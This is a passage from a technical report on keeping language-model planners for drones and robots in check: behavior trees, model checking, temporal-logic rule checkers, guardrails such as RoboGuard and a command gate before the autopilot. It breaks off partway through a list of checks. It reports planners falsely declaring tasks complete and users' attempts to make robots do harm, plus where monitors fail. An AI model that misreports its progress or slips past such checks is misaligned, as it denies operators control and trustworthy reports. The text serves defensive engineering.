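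### How a tree runs

A program sends a signal called a tick to the root of the tree at a fixed rate, say ten times a second. The root passes the tick to its children, and they pass it to theirs. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns success, failure or running. "Running" means the work is under way, so a node that starts a two-minute flight can return without waiting for the flight to finish.

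*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) describes the standard node types. The leaf nodes are actions, which carry out commands, and conditions, which test a statement and return success or failure but never running. Above them, a sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, and returns that value. It succeeds only if all its children succeed. A fallback ticks its children in the same order until one returns success or running, and fails only if they all fail.

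A small tree for the surveillance drone could look like this:

- Root (sequence)
  - Fence branch (fallback)
    - Condition: is the drone far enough from the fence to stop?
    - Action: brake and back away from the fence
  - Battery branch (fallback)
    - Condition: is there enough charge to fly home and keep the reserve?
    - Action: fly home and land
  - Mission branch (sequence), which the planner supplies
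    - Action: fly to sector A
    - Action: watch sector A for twenty minutes
    - Action: fly home and land

Engineers write the fence and battery branches and fix their positions in the tree. The planner can fill only the mission branch, which receives a tick only after both safety branches return success. The order of the safety branches also determines which backup takes priority when both apply.

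Suppose the planner misreads the order and writes a thirty-minute watch. At first, the fence and battery conditions are true at each tick, so both safety branches return success and the tick reaches the mission branch, which returns running. The flight home takes 133 seconds and the reserve is 180, so the battery condition fails when less than 313 seconds of charge remain, about twenty-two and a half minutes into the watch. On that tick, the battery branch moves on to "fly home and land", which returns running. The root stops there without ticking the mission branch, and the tree's software halts the watch. The drone turns for home within a tenth of a second, without waiting for the planner.

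The battery condition also needs protection against chatter. On the way home, the drone's remaining charge falls about as fast as the charge it needs to get back, so a small gauge error could make the condition true again and turn the drone around. Once the condition fails, it should stay false until someone recharges the battery.

The word "sequence" is also ambiguous. Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, distinguishes a plain sequence, which resumes the child that was running, from a reactive one, which starts again from the first child on every tick. The surveillance drone needs both. Its root must be reactive so that the battery is checked before the mission resumes. Its mission branch must be a plain sequence, or the drone would set off for home, find on the next tick that it was no longer in sector A, and go back. Two popular software libraries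 use the name differently. A sequence in PyTrees corresponds to a reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *BehaVerify*). A language model that has learned from examples of both could easily write the wrong one.

### Adding a learned subtree without losing the guarantees

Sprague and Ögren worked out when engineers can add a learned controller to a tree and keep the guarantees that the tree already had. Their design is a sequence with three children:

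Sequence( Fallback(*safe?*, *emergency*), Fallback(*time left?*, *trusted*), *learned* )

The emergency subtree takes over when the system gets too close to an unsafe region. The trusted subtree, a hand-designed controller, takes over when the learned controller has used up a fixed time limit. Otherwise, the learned controller runs. Under certain conditions, this tree always keeps the system out of the unsafe region and brings it to its goal within a bounded time.

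Safety requires a buffer around the unsafe region, and the emergency subtree must be able to bring the system out of any state in the buffer without entering that region. The buffer must also be wider than the farthest that any other subtree can move the system in one tick, so that the learned controller cannot cross it between ticks. The emergency subtree then takes control at the first tick inside the buffer, where it can still keep the system safe. This is the same induction argument that supports the switch, with the tick as the interval between checks.

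To guarantee that the tree also reaches the goal, the trusted subtree must have the same goal as the learned one and reach it in finite time from wherever the emergency subtree leaves the system. It must do so without triggering the emergency subtree again, or the two could keep undoing each other's progress forever. If these conditions hold, then at worst the learned controller uses up its time limit without reaching the goal, and the tree then behaves as if that controller were not there.

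The simplest version of the theorem requires the emergency subtree to accept as safe exactly those states from which the trusted subtree can succeed. Engineers would rarely manage this. A second version relaxes the requirement by using the usual remedy for rapid switching between the two subtrees. The emergency subtree hands back control only when the system is well inside the trusted subtree's working region, and takes it again only when the system leaves a larger region.

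Sprague and Ögren tested the design on a simulated cart that swings a pendulum upright. A neural network trained on 354,918 examples of optimal control took 10.25 seconds, almost exactly the best possible time. The trusted controller took 20.16 seconds. The combined tree took 14.79 seconds, so adding the guarantees made the swing-up about four and a half seconds slower than with the network alone.

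Only the safety part of this result applies to a language-model planner. It holds for any mission branch if every action in the library respects the limit on movement per tick and returns promptly. An action that blocked the tick for five seconds would suspend both safety branches for 75 metres of flight at cruising speed. The proof also uses the system's actual state and assumes that the program executing the tree keeps running, so the verified switch should stay in place underneath.

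The other half needs a trusted subtree with the same goal. Engineers could write one that watches a given sector for twenty minutes, but it would have to get the sector from the planner. If the planner had misread the order, the trusted subtree would watch the wrong sector.

### Choosing a tree, filling in its values or writing a new one

The more freedom engineers give the planner over the mission branch, the less they can check before takeoff.

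| What the planner does | What engineers can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of several fixed trees | Every tree, before the flight | The choice of tree |
| Fills in values, such as a sector and a duration | Every tree over the whole allowed range, before the flight; each value's type and range, when it arrives | An allowed value that the commander did not mean |
| Writes a new tree | Format, action names and values, when the tree arrives; the tree's logic, if there is time for a model checker | The order of steps, a missing step or the whole goal |

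Supplying values is harder for a model than choosing a behavior, judging by experiments on a small DJI Tello drone and a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, trigger ready-made behaviors through a fixed tree, and ran each scenario ten times. When a user told either robot to jump, which neither could do, the system refused every time. When asked to switch the drone to hand-gesture control, the model was right in all ten runs. Timed moves and turns required it to supply a direction and a duration, and it interpreted those commands correctly in only seven or eight runs out of ten. A range check would not catch most such errors, because a wrong duration, such as four seconds instead of five, can still be within the allowed range.

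Limiting the options at each node of the tree helps the model choose correctly. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), a small language model with 3 billion parameters chose skills and objects for a simulated robot arm that sorted groceries into bins. When each node offered only the options that made sense at that stage, the model chose correctly in 113 of 120 saved situations, and the robot finished 18 of 30 full tasks. When every node offered every option, the model chose correctly in 90 of the 120 situations, and the robot finished none of the tasks. After picking up an object, the model kept choosing to pick something up.

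Wake and Wagle also kept the model from deciding whether a step was complete. After each action, a separate check looked at the state of the simulated world, and the tree advanced only if the action had worked. In a wider set of manipulation tasks, the model reported completion eight times, and the check blocked seven of those reports because the task was not complete. A drone's tree should have such checks too.

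### How often generated trees are well formed, and how often they are right

A planner that writes its own trees can handle orders that nobody anticipated. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses such a planner for robot swarms. The system translates a spoken or typed command into English and passes it to a classifier that refuses unsafe requests. A language model then writes a tree in XML from a list of permitted actions and conditions in its prompt. Before the tree can run, a parser rejects it if the XML is malformed, a required part is missing or any node is not on the list.

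Majeed and Majid compared eleven open models and trained one of the best, the 10-billion-parameter Falcon3, on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees. They tested it on 50 new commands. With no example trees in the prompt, training raised the share of its trees that the parser accepted from 0 to 72 percent. With two examples, the share rose from 94 to 98 percent. Even a low acceptance rate is safe in one sense, because a rejected tree never runs.

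It is unknown how often the accepted trees were right, because Majeed and Majid measured how closely the text of each tree matched a reference tree. They acknowledge that a close match does not establish whether the tree would do what the user asked. For example, if the user asked the surveillance drone to watch sector A, a tree that watches sector B would still match the reference almost perfectly.

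Two other research groups ran their generated trees. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a robot, and tested it on 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) had a coding agent retrieve the robot's list of skills, write a tree and submit it for checking, with up to five retries. They tested the agent on 110 simulated tasks, and in some runs gave it templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn.

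| Model and setting | Tasks | Well formed | Task achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2, no example | 52 | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, no example | 52 | 87% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with templates | 110 | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with templates | 110 | 90% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without templates | 110 | 88% | 50% |

The first two rows come from Izzo and colleagues and the rest from Salfity and colleagues, whose "well formed" figures count only the first attempt. The two sets of results can't be compared because the tasks differ. Within each set, whether a tree is well formed is a poor predictor of whether it achieves its task. Without templates, Gemma wrote almost as many well-formed trees as with them but achieved far fewer tasks.

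Most of Gemma's failures without templates were visible, because the tree reported an error or never passed the check. But in 13 of the 110 tasks, the tree ran to the end even though the robot had not done what the user asked. With Sonnet, this happened twice without templates and never with them. Better models make such failures rarer, so operators will be less ready for them.

### Model checking a tree with BehaVerify

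A model checker can check what a tree does, which a parser can't because it checks only the tree's parts. The model checker explores every state that a finite system can reach and either confirms a property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property. BehaVerify, a tool by Serbinowska and colleagues, translates behavior trees into input for the existing model checker nuXmv.

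The engineer describes the tree, its surroundings and the required properties in one file. The file represents the surroundings as variables with limited values, such as a position on a grid and a battery level that is normal, low or critical. Where the engineer cannot predict a value, such as the next gust or message, the file lists the possibilities and the model checker tries them all.

BehaVerify treats a whole tick as one step, whereas the obvious translation treats each visit to a node as a step, which makes the search very long for a large tree. BehaVerify can do this because a tick contains no loops and visits nodes in a fixed order, so the tool can calculate every node's return value from the variables without storing it. For a tree of 263 nodes, this cut one check from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With 519 nodes, the obvious translation exceeded a five-minute limit, while BehaVerify's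 translation took 2.24 seconds even for 2,055 nodes.

BehaVerify can prove that a property holds in every reachable state, for example that a drone never enters an obstacle's cell. It can also prove properties about order and time. Serbinowska and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves in an arbitrary direction on each tick. The drone is not guaranteed to reach its goal, since the counterexample has it moving back and forth between north and south forever, but the goal always remains reachable.

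The tool also found a mistake in a safety branch of a drone controller that Ingrand had published, some of whose properties he had checked with a different tool. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the controller as closely as they could and checked whether the landing action always runs when the battery is critical. They found a case where it does not. If the battery first becomes low, the drone starts a navigation action inside a sequence with memory. When the battery then becomes critical, the sequence resumes that action and skips the battery checks, so the drone fails to land. The earlier verification missed this because a model checker tests only the properties that engineers specify, and none of those had covered the battery.

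BehaVerify also handles neuro-symbolic behavior trees, in which some of the leaves are neural networks. In one test, a network steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. Position and goal had only 10,000 possible combinations, so BehaVerify ran the network on all of them and gave nuXmv the resulting table. Serbinowska and colleagues tried two networks, one with perfect accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95 percent. Both provably avoided every obstacle, but only the perfect one provably reached its goals, because the other could stop the drone partway and keep it there.

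Nobody could make such a table for a language model, because it could receive an unlimited number of different orders. But engineers can represent its decision as an arbitrary choice among the tree's options. If a safety property holds for every possible choice, it holds whatever the model picks. A guarantee that the watch will be finished would fail this test, because one of the options is to leave.

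These proofs cover the tree's logic. They assume that every node returns at once and that the surroundings change only between ticks, and their model, a grid with three battery levels, does not include braking distances. The proofs are quick enough to use during a mission. Translation took at most three seconds in the scaling tests, and Salfity and colleagues report that a coding agent already connected to the robot needed 5 to 10 seconds to write a tree. The drone could keep running its old tree while a computer checked the new one against properties that engineers had already written.

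### Building the tree from timed rules

*Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dong, Huang and Han, 2026) generates trees from rules instead of having a language model write them. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which can state time limits in seconds.

The algorithm divides the workspace into cells and tracks, for each possible state, which tasks are complete and how long each timer has run. It then discards every state from which some rule is impossible to satisfy, for instance because the shortest route to a target takes longer than the time left. Discarding one state can make a rule impossible to satisfy from others, so the algorithm repeats this step until it finds no more states to discard. The remaining states form the "winning set", which plays the same role for deadlines as the recoverable states do for the fence.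 The finished tree lets the robot move or wait only if it will still be in the winning set afterwards.

Dong and colleagues prove that such a tree satisfies all its rules under four assumptions: the robot can always wait and makes only finitely many moves in a finite time; the rules are achievable from the starting state; some action is always available; and the surroundings cannot block the robot's movement forever. The last assumption looks too weak for rules with deadlines. A gust that held the drone back for a minute would not block it forever, but could make it miss a 35-second deadline unless the model already allowed for such delays.

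The simulations covered 30 scenarios, with ten randomized trials each. In each of the five scenario categories, the robot satisfied every rule in an average of 96 to 100 percent of trials. The figure fell to 86 percent in the scenario whose deadline was a tenth longer than the shortest possible trip. Under the theorem's assumptions, no trial should fail, so either some trials broke an assumption or the software did not fully match the theory.

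They also flew a quadrotor in an indoor space of 4 by 8 metres, as if it were monitoring a gas plant. Six rules applied at once:

- never touch an obstacle
- stay out of a danger zone between 55 and 75 seconds into the flight
- reach the north sensor within the first 30 seconds
- for 105 seconds after the shift starts, never go more than 60 seconds without a visit to the north sensor
- reach the south sensor within 35 seconds of being at the north one
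- after a leak alarm, get to a valve within 35 seconds and stay there for 10

The drone satisfied all six in a 192-second flight. When a disturbance pushed it away from the valve, the tree brought it back and it completed the ten seconds in time. This single flight in a known room shows that the method can run on real hardware, but not how reliable it is.

Unlike a tree written by a language model, a synthesized tree cannot leave out a step that the rules require. Synthesis requires a fixed map and more computing time as the map grows. It took 1.8 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid and 25 seconds on a 35-by-35 grid, and the theoretical upper bound on this time grows exponentially with the number of rules. With cells 100 metres wide, the surveillance drone's area would have 3,600 cells, so synthesis might take a little over a minute if the trend continued. Someone also has to turn the commander's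 order into rules. If a language model does that, it can put the wrong sector in the rules, and the algorithm will then build a tree that follows the rules correctly but watches the wrong sector.

### Where the method fails

A behavior tree that names the wrong sector also passes the parser and the model checker, because neither has a record of what the commander meant. This problem needs separate treatment. The other weaknesses are in the conditions and the action library, which engineers control.

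A condition can return the wrong result if its sensor data is wrong. If the surveillance drone's gauge overstates the charge by 10 percent of a full battery, the error equals three minutes of flight, which is the whole reserve. The tree runs correctly at every tick and the drone leaves when required, but it gets home with an empty battery. A frozen sensor is worse because the condition can stay true indefinitely. Engineers can make a condition fail when its reading is more than a second old, and they can give the model checker separate variables for the true charge and the displayed charge.

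Conditions about the outside world are harder to check reliably than battery level. Wake and Wagle acknowledge that some of their checks used internal simulator data that a real robot would not have. A real drone can measure its position fairly well, but checking that "the truck is still in view" depends on an image classifier that can be wrong. Safety branches should avoid such conditions where possible, and they should never take a condition's value from the language model's output.

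The library can also lack an action that an order requires. Salfity and colleagues gave their agents ten requests that the robot had no skills for, such as following something continuously or counting objects. Sonnet refused seven and Gemma refused five in simulation, and each refused seven on a real wheeled robot. In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, an agent told to call the elevator might have the robot drive there and wait. If the surveillance drone's library has "fly to" and "circle" but not "follow", an order to follow a truck could produce a tree that circles the truck's old position. Every action in that tree has passed its tests, and the tree will report success even though the drone didn't follow the truck.

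One remedy is to add an explicit "cannot do this" option. Wake and Wagle tried it on 60 cases, half of which had no valid answer. The model correctly declined 28 of those 30, but it answered only 17 of the other 30 correctly. A planner that declined so readily would be hard to use. Salfity and colleagues suggest having the agent describe its tree in plain language before the robot runs it, though they have not tested this. The operator might then notice that "follow" had become "circle", if the description was accurate and the operator had time to read it.

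## Checking plans against written rules

A planner restricted to tested actions can still put them in a forbidden order. The surveillance drone has tested actions for flying into zone R and for waiting for authorization, but it must wait for authorization before it enters the zone. Neither a fence check nor a range check on a single value can enforce this rule, because the rule depends on what has already happened. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, and a program checks the plan against them before and during the flight.

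### From a sentence to an automaton

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, survey two such languages for robots: signal temporal logic, which Dong and colleagues used for rules with deadlines, and the simpler linear temporal logic. Linear temporal logic treats a flight as a sequence of steps. At each step, some basic statements are true and the rest are false. For the drone, let *r* stand for "the drone is in zone R" and *a* for "authorization is in force". The usual signs for "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if, then" (→) combine statements about one step, and temporal operators connect the steps:

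- G *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step
- F *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* becomes true at some step, and *p* is true at every step before that
- *p* W *q* ("weak until"): the same, except that *q* may never become true, and then *p* must stay true throughout

"Do not enter zone R until authorized" becomes

¬*r* W *a*

The ordinary "until" would be wrong here because it requires authorization to come eventually. A drone that never went near zone R would still break the rule if the commander never authorized entry.

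Standard software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads one step at a time and keeps only the history needed to check the rule. The automaton for this rule has three states.

| Current state | Next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | No authorization, drone outside zone R | Waiting |
| Waiting | Authorization in force | Cleared |
| Waiting | No authorization, drone in zone R | Violated |
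| Cleared | Anything | Cleared |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

Suppose the commander wants a photograph of the road in zone R after the watch. Here are two plans the planner might write, with the automaton's state after each step.

| Step | Rejected plan | State | Accepted plan | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly to sector A | Waiting | Fly to sector A | Waiting |
| 2 | Watch for twenty minutes | Waiting | Watch for twenty minutes | Waiting |
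| 3 | Fly into zone R | Violated | Hold outside zone R until authorized | Cleared |
| 4 | Photograph the road | Violated | Fly into zone R and photograph the road | Cleared |
| 5 | Fly home | Violated | Fly home | Cleared |

Before takeoff, the checker has to assume that the hold in the accepted plan will end only after authorization arrives, so the automaton should run again during the flight, on real events. The value of *a* must come from the commander's radio link, because a planner that set *a* itself could misread a message and clear itself to enter. A checker that computes *r* only at the waypoints can miss an entry into zone R, because a straight flight between two waypoints outside the zone can cross it.

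With reliable values for *a* and *r*, the automaton contains accumulated planner error much as the switch does. This works for prohibitions but not for a duty such as "after entering zone R, send a report", or G(*r* → F *s*), where *s* means that the drone sends the report. No single step breaks this rule, since the report could always come later. A checker can reject a plan that ends without a report, but it cannot ensure that the drone sends one, because the radio may be broken.

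### Refuse, explain or repair

When a plan fails the check, the simplest response is to refuse it and let the drone hover or continue with the last accepted plan. This is safe, but the mission stops making progress.

The checker can instead return the reason for a rejection to the planner and ask for another attempt. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, did this with GPT-4 planning household tasks one action at a time. Their checker, an automaton, blocks any action that would break a rule. A language model then turns the automaton's record into a short explanation, and the planner tries again from the same point. In one demonstration, a Spot robot had to put a book on a shelf under ten rules, including one to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. The planner tried to pick up the book, received the explanation and sent the robot to the coffee machine.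 Later the planner twice declared the task finished, and the checker blocked it both times because the robot still had places to visit.

Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, object that steps that are each acceptable can still lead to a point from which the goal can't be reached. Their system has the model write a complete plan, checks all of it, and asks for a whole new plan if the check fails. In their example, a driver must visit cities C and D before city G. The model proposed the route A, B, C, B, F, G, which skipped D. The checker returned the route along with the rule it broke, and the model wrote a longer route that went through D. On 50 block-stacking problems, the model succeeded noticeably more often when told why its plan was invalid than when told only that it was invalid. It rarely succeeded on the first attempt.

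SafePilot guarantees that any plan it releases satisfies the formulas, but it may release none. In the main tests, it stopped after 20 failed attempts. If each attempt took the drone's planner 3.1 seconds, the slowest median that Ramos Silva and Burke measured, 20 attempts would take about a minute. The drone has only two and a half minutes to spare in the whole mission, so a limit of three or four attempts would make more sense in flight.

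A third option is to compute the compliant plan nearest to the rejected one. A program can search through combinations of map positions and automaton states, with a penalty for each step it adds or removes. For the rejected plan above, it could add a hold before zone R or remove the visit to zone R. Both plans obey the rule, but only the first can produce the photograph, and the program will choose it only if someone has set a higher penalty for removing the visit than for adding the hold. A safety filter has a similar weakness, since it can slide the drone along the fence to a place nobody told it to go.

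Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe their system, RoboGuard, as following the planner's plan as closely as the rules allow. However, their published algorithm returns the plan if it passes and otherwise returns only the safety specification. If the drone's plan failed, RoboGuard would instruct the drone to stay out of zone R but give it no mission, which is close to a refusal.

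### Results with household, patrol and farm robots

Yang and colleagues tested their checker on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also covered objects.

| System | Room rules: safe | Room rules: task done | Object rules: safe | Object rules: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
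| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Checker with unreviewed formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Checker with expert-reviewed formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100 percent figures are unsurprising, because a working checker with the right formulas could hardly score less. A run counted as safe if it never entered a state that the automaton marked as invalid, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The row above them is more informative because it shows the effect of mistranslated rules. These let the robot break the original rules and also stopped it from finishing tasks, since a wrong formula blocks acceptable actions as well.

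On the physical Spot robot, the planner with rules in its prompt broke at least one in every run with more than five rules. The checker with reviewed formulas prevented all violations. Newer models than GPT-4 would probably follow a list of ten rules better, but putting rules in a prompt still doesn't guarantee that the planner will follow them.

RoboGuard handles rules such as "do not harm people" or "avoid hazardous areas", which are too general to translate into formulas in advance because what they forbid depends on what is nearby. A separate language model receives the rules, a description of the robot and the current map, and writes formulas that name actual places and objects. It never receives the user's messages, so those messages cannot make it drop a rule. When the robot discovers a person, the model adds a formula that keeps the robot from driving into them.

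Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against users who deliberately tried to make a wheeled robot do harm. In simulation, it cut the success rate of these attempts from 92.3 to 2.3 percent, and the robot still completed every safe task. In the hardest setting, where the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, 5.2 percent of attempts succeeded. On the real robot, none of the 35 harmful requests succeeded.

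The researchers also prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures therefore came from missing or wrong formulas. To write the right formulas in some tests, for example, the model had to recognize that a hammer could serve as a weapon. The formulas got worse when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing them, and successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

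Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish* (2026), use disagreement between models to find such errors. An order for a farm robot goes to two separate copies of Claude. One writes the plan and the other writes a formula, and they share only the number of tasks each found in the order. A program then generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, a model from another company, judges whether these runs match the order. If they match, a model checker tests the plan against the formula. The system handled 63 of 70 attempts correctly across 14 missions. The checks found 16 conflicts, and the system resolved 10 of them by itself.

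When the plan and the formula disagree, either could be wrong. The system treats the formula as wrong until GPT-5 approves the sample runs, and after that it treats the plan as wrong. Both can also be wrong when they agree, because two copies of the same model may misread an order in the same way, or the order itself may be a mistake. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The resulting mission passed every check in all five attempts, although the robot would have had to leave the field to complete it. A geofence beneath the planner would have kept the robot from leaving.

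### One sentence, three formulas

A checker can prove that a plan satisfies a formula, but not that the formula expresses what the commander meant, because nobody has written the commander's meaning in a formal language. Even the short rule about zone R has at least three plausible translations, and some flights satisfy one translation but violate another.

| Flight | ¬*r* W *a* | ¬*r* U *a* | G(*r* → *a*) |
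|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization comes, and the drone stays out | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Authorization comes, then the drone enters | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The commander gives authorization and withdraws it, then the drone enters | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| The drone enters, then authorization comes | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Most commanders would probably want G(*r* → *a*), which allows the drone in zone R only while authorization is in force. But if the commander withdraws authorization while the drone is inside, the drone immediately and unavoidably breaks the rule. A practical rule would also need a time limit for leaving, and someone would have to ask the commander how long that should be.

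People who work with these formulas daily make this kind of mistake. SafePilot requires a human expert to approve every formula. In its driving example, the rule was "You should have been to C and D before you go to G", and the approved formula used the ordinary "until". That formula requires the driver to visit C and D even if the driver never goes to G. The mistake did no harm in the example because the driver had to reach G anyway. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used to teach GPT-4 to translate pairs the sentence "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B, which is the reverse.

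Restricting the logic can also lead to a wrong translation. Zuzuárregui and Carpin use a fragment of temporal logic without "always" or "weak until", so that a finite run can show that a formula holds. In that fragment, the zone R rule needs a statement *e* for the end of the mission, giving ¬*r* U (*a* ∨ *e*). If the translation leaves out *e*, the checker will reject every mission without an authorization.

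### How often the translation is wrong

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models from 2025 fifteen requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, the best model was right 83 percent of the time and the worst 63 percent. Newer models probably do better, but the pattern of errors is still useful to someone writing rules for a drone.

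A short requirement can be harder to translate than a long one. All six models were right every time on a long rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because its wording maps closely onto the operators. They did worst on a short rule that allowed a manual override except under two military conditions, EMCON and HERO. Only 17 percent of those translations were right. Four of the six models failed all five times, so taking a majority vote among repeated attempts would not have helped them.

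The typical wrong formula stated that if neither condition was active, the override was permitted. An "if, then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this formula placed no restriction on the override during EMCON or HERO, the only times when the rule was supposed to forbid it. The same mistake with zone R would produce "if authorization is in force, the drone may enter", which every unauthorized entry satisfies. Rules that grant permission with exceptions are common in military orders, so engineers should check the direction of every "if, then" statement.

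A formula also has to refer to the right things. Matching words such as "the hospital" to entries on the system's map is called grounding, and it is often harder than getting the logic right. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, in three settings. Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time, but when the grounding also had to be right, its score fell to 74 percent for traffic lights, 59 percent for search and rescue, and 39 percent for a warehouse, where people referred to the same item in many different ways. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced the benchmark used in these tests, argues that scores that ignore grounding overstate performance.

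GinSign first chooses an action from a list of the system's actions, then considers only names of the right type, so it cannot invent a place, as general models often do. This raised the scores to 98, 93 and 95 percent. On a set of harder requirements, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 8 to 15 percent of the formulas produced by models from 2024 were correct, mostly because the models used names that did not exist in the system. The paper's own translator reached 28 percent.

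The checker can easily detect an invented name by looking it up, but a real name for the wrong object passes that test. In search and rescue, about one GinSign formula in fifteen was still wrong. If the commander says "stay away from the hospital" and the map has two, a formula that names the wrong one is well formed. The checker will let the drone fly over the hospital the commander wanted to protect, without reporting a violation.

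Errors in translating the rules also do not average out over a long mission, because a mistranslated rule produces the same wrong result every time it applies, until someone notices the mistake.

### Who checks the formula

Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that engineers cannot trust model-written specifications without checking them, since a subtle flaw could undermine the guarantee the monitor is meant to provide. The usual solution is to have experts review the specifications. Yang and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one.

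Written rules are still hard for people to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a given set of rules would always lead a robot team to win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve the rules, and when the rules allowed a loss, they missed it more often than they caught it. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Writing the formulas out in English did not measurably improve accuracy, though participants preferred it.

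This task was harder than comparing one formula with one sentence, because participants had to imagine every game that the rules allowed. Reviewers of a single zone R rule would probably do better. But approving a drone's full set of rules is much like the task in the experiment, and a reviewer who tends to approve is more likely to let faulty rules through.

Showing people example flights may be more reliable than showing them formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only labels example runs as acceptable or not. The program finds a run on which the remaining candidate formulas disagree, asks the user about it, and discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. Two questions would be enough for the commander to separate the three versions of the zone R rule. The first is whether the drone may finish a mission in which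 authorization never comes and it stays out of the zone. The second is whether it may enter after the commander has withdrawn authorization. The commander can answer both without knowing formal logic, but the method assumes that the user knows the right answers and that the right formula is among the candidates.

A translator that asks for help only when a translation is uncertain would save the commander's time. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes one with a statistical guarantee on how often its formulas are correct. The guarantee may not hold for tasks unlike those used to set it up, and an unexpected order mid-mission could easily be such a task.

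For a drone, it helps to separate standing rules from rules that arrive during the flight. Engineers can translate "never enter a closed zone without authorization" into a formula once, test it on dozens of example flights and reuse it on every mission. During the flight, the language model should fill in the name of a zone in a tested formula rather than write a new one, and the operator can confirm the zone on a map. This leaves grounding as the main source of error, and an operator can check a highlighted area much faster than a line of logic.

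## Placing a command gate in front of the autopilot

A plan that passes its rule check still reaches the autopilot as separate commands, and the planner can add or change commands during the flight. A command gate between the planner and the autopilot checks each command as it arrives. The autopilot already has some protections, so a builder should first find out what they cover.

### What the autopilot does without the planner

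Once the drone has a target position, it can fly there without the planner. PX4's nested control loops convert the distance to the target into a velocity, up to a fixed maximum, and then into a tilt and motor commands. If the motors can't supply enough thrust for both vertical and horizontal motion, PX4 prioritizes vertical thrust, so the drone holds its height but falls behind on its course. If the planner stops responding just after sending "fly to sector A", the drone still completes the flight and then hovers.

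The autopilot also has failsafes, which are automatic responses to specific faults. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes failsafes for a low battery, a lost radio link, a poor position estimate and a geofence breach, among others. Depending on the settings, the drone hovers, returns, lands or stops its motors.

Some of these failsafes cover less than their names suggest. The ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. A newer option adds an inner fence that triggers earlier, but it is off by default, and the operator must set its margin to at least the stopping distance. When a command sends the drone to a single point, PX4 checks the point but not the route to it. This doesn't matter for the surveillance drone's square geofence, because a straight line between two points in a square stays inside it, but the route could still cross zone R. PX4 does check every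 leg of a mission that the operator uploads as a whole. The battery failsafe that accounts for the distance home works only if someone has entered the battery's capacity. PX4 leaves that setting empty by default and gives no warning.

The failsafe for a lost link may not detect a failed planner. The ground station regularly sends the autopilot a heartbeat message to show that the ground software is running. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes how ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot, responds when no heartbeat arrives for five seconds. If the gate sends the heartbeat, it will keep doing so while the language model is stuck, so the gate needs a separate timer for the planner.

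According to ArduPilot's *Failsafe* page, a vehicle that changes flight mode in a failsafe stays in the new mode until the pilot changes it. This is sensible when the pilot is a person, but a planner with access to the mode command could turn a drone around while it was flying home on a low battery. The gate should therefore reject mode changes from the planner while a failsafe is active.

### Seven checks on one command

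Ramos Silva and Burke built a command gate into DroneServer, the software that connected language models to drones in their trials. DroneServer offers a model 98 tools, which are functions such as "take off" or "read the battery level". The model calls them through the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. Every call goes through seven checks in a fixed order.

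Suppose the planner orders the surveillance drone to fly to the centre of sector A at a height of 80 metres. A gate with the same seven checks could handle the command like this:

1. **Authentication.** The gate confirms that the command comes from the planner and not from some other program on the network.
2. **State.** It confirms that it has a working connection to the drone and that nobody has ordered an emergency stop.
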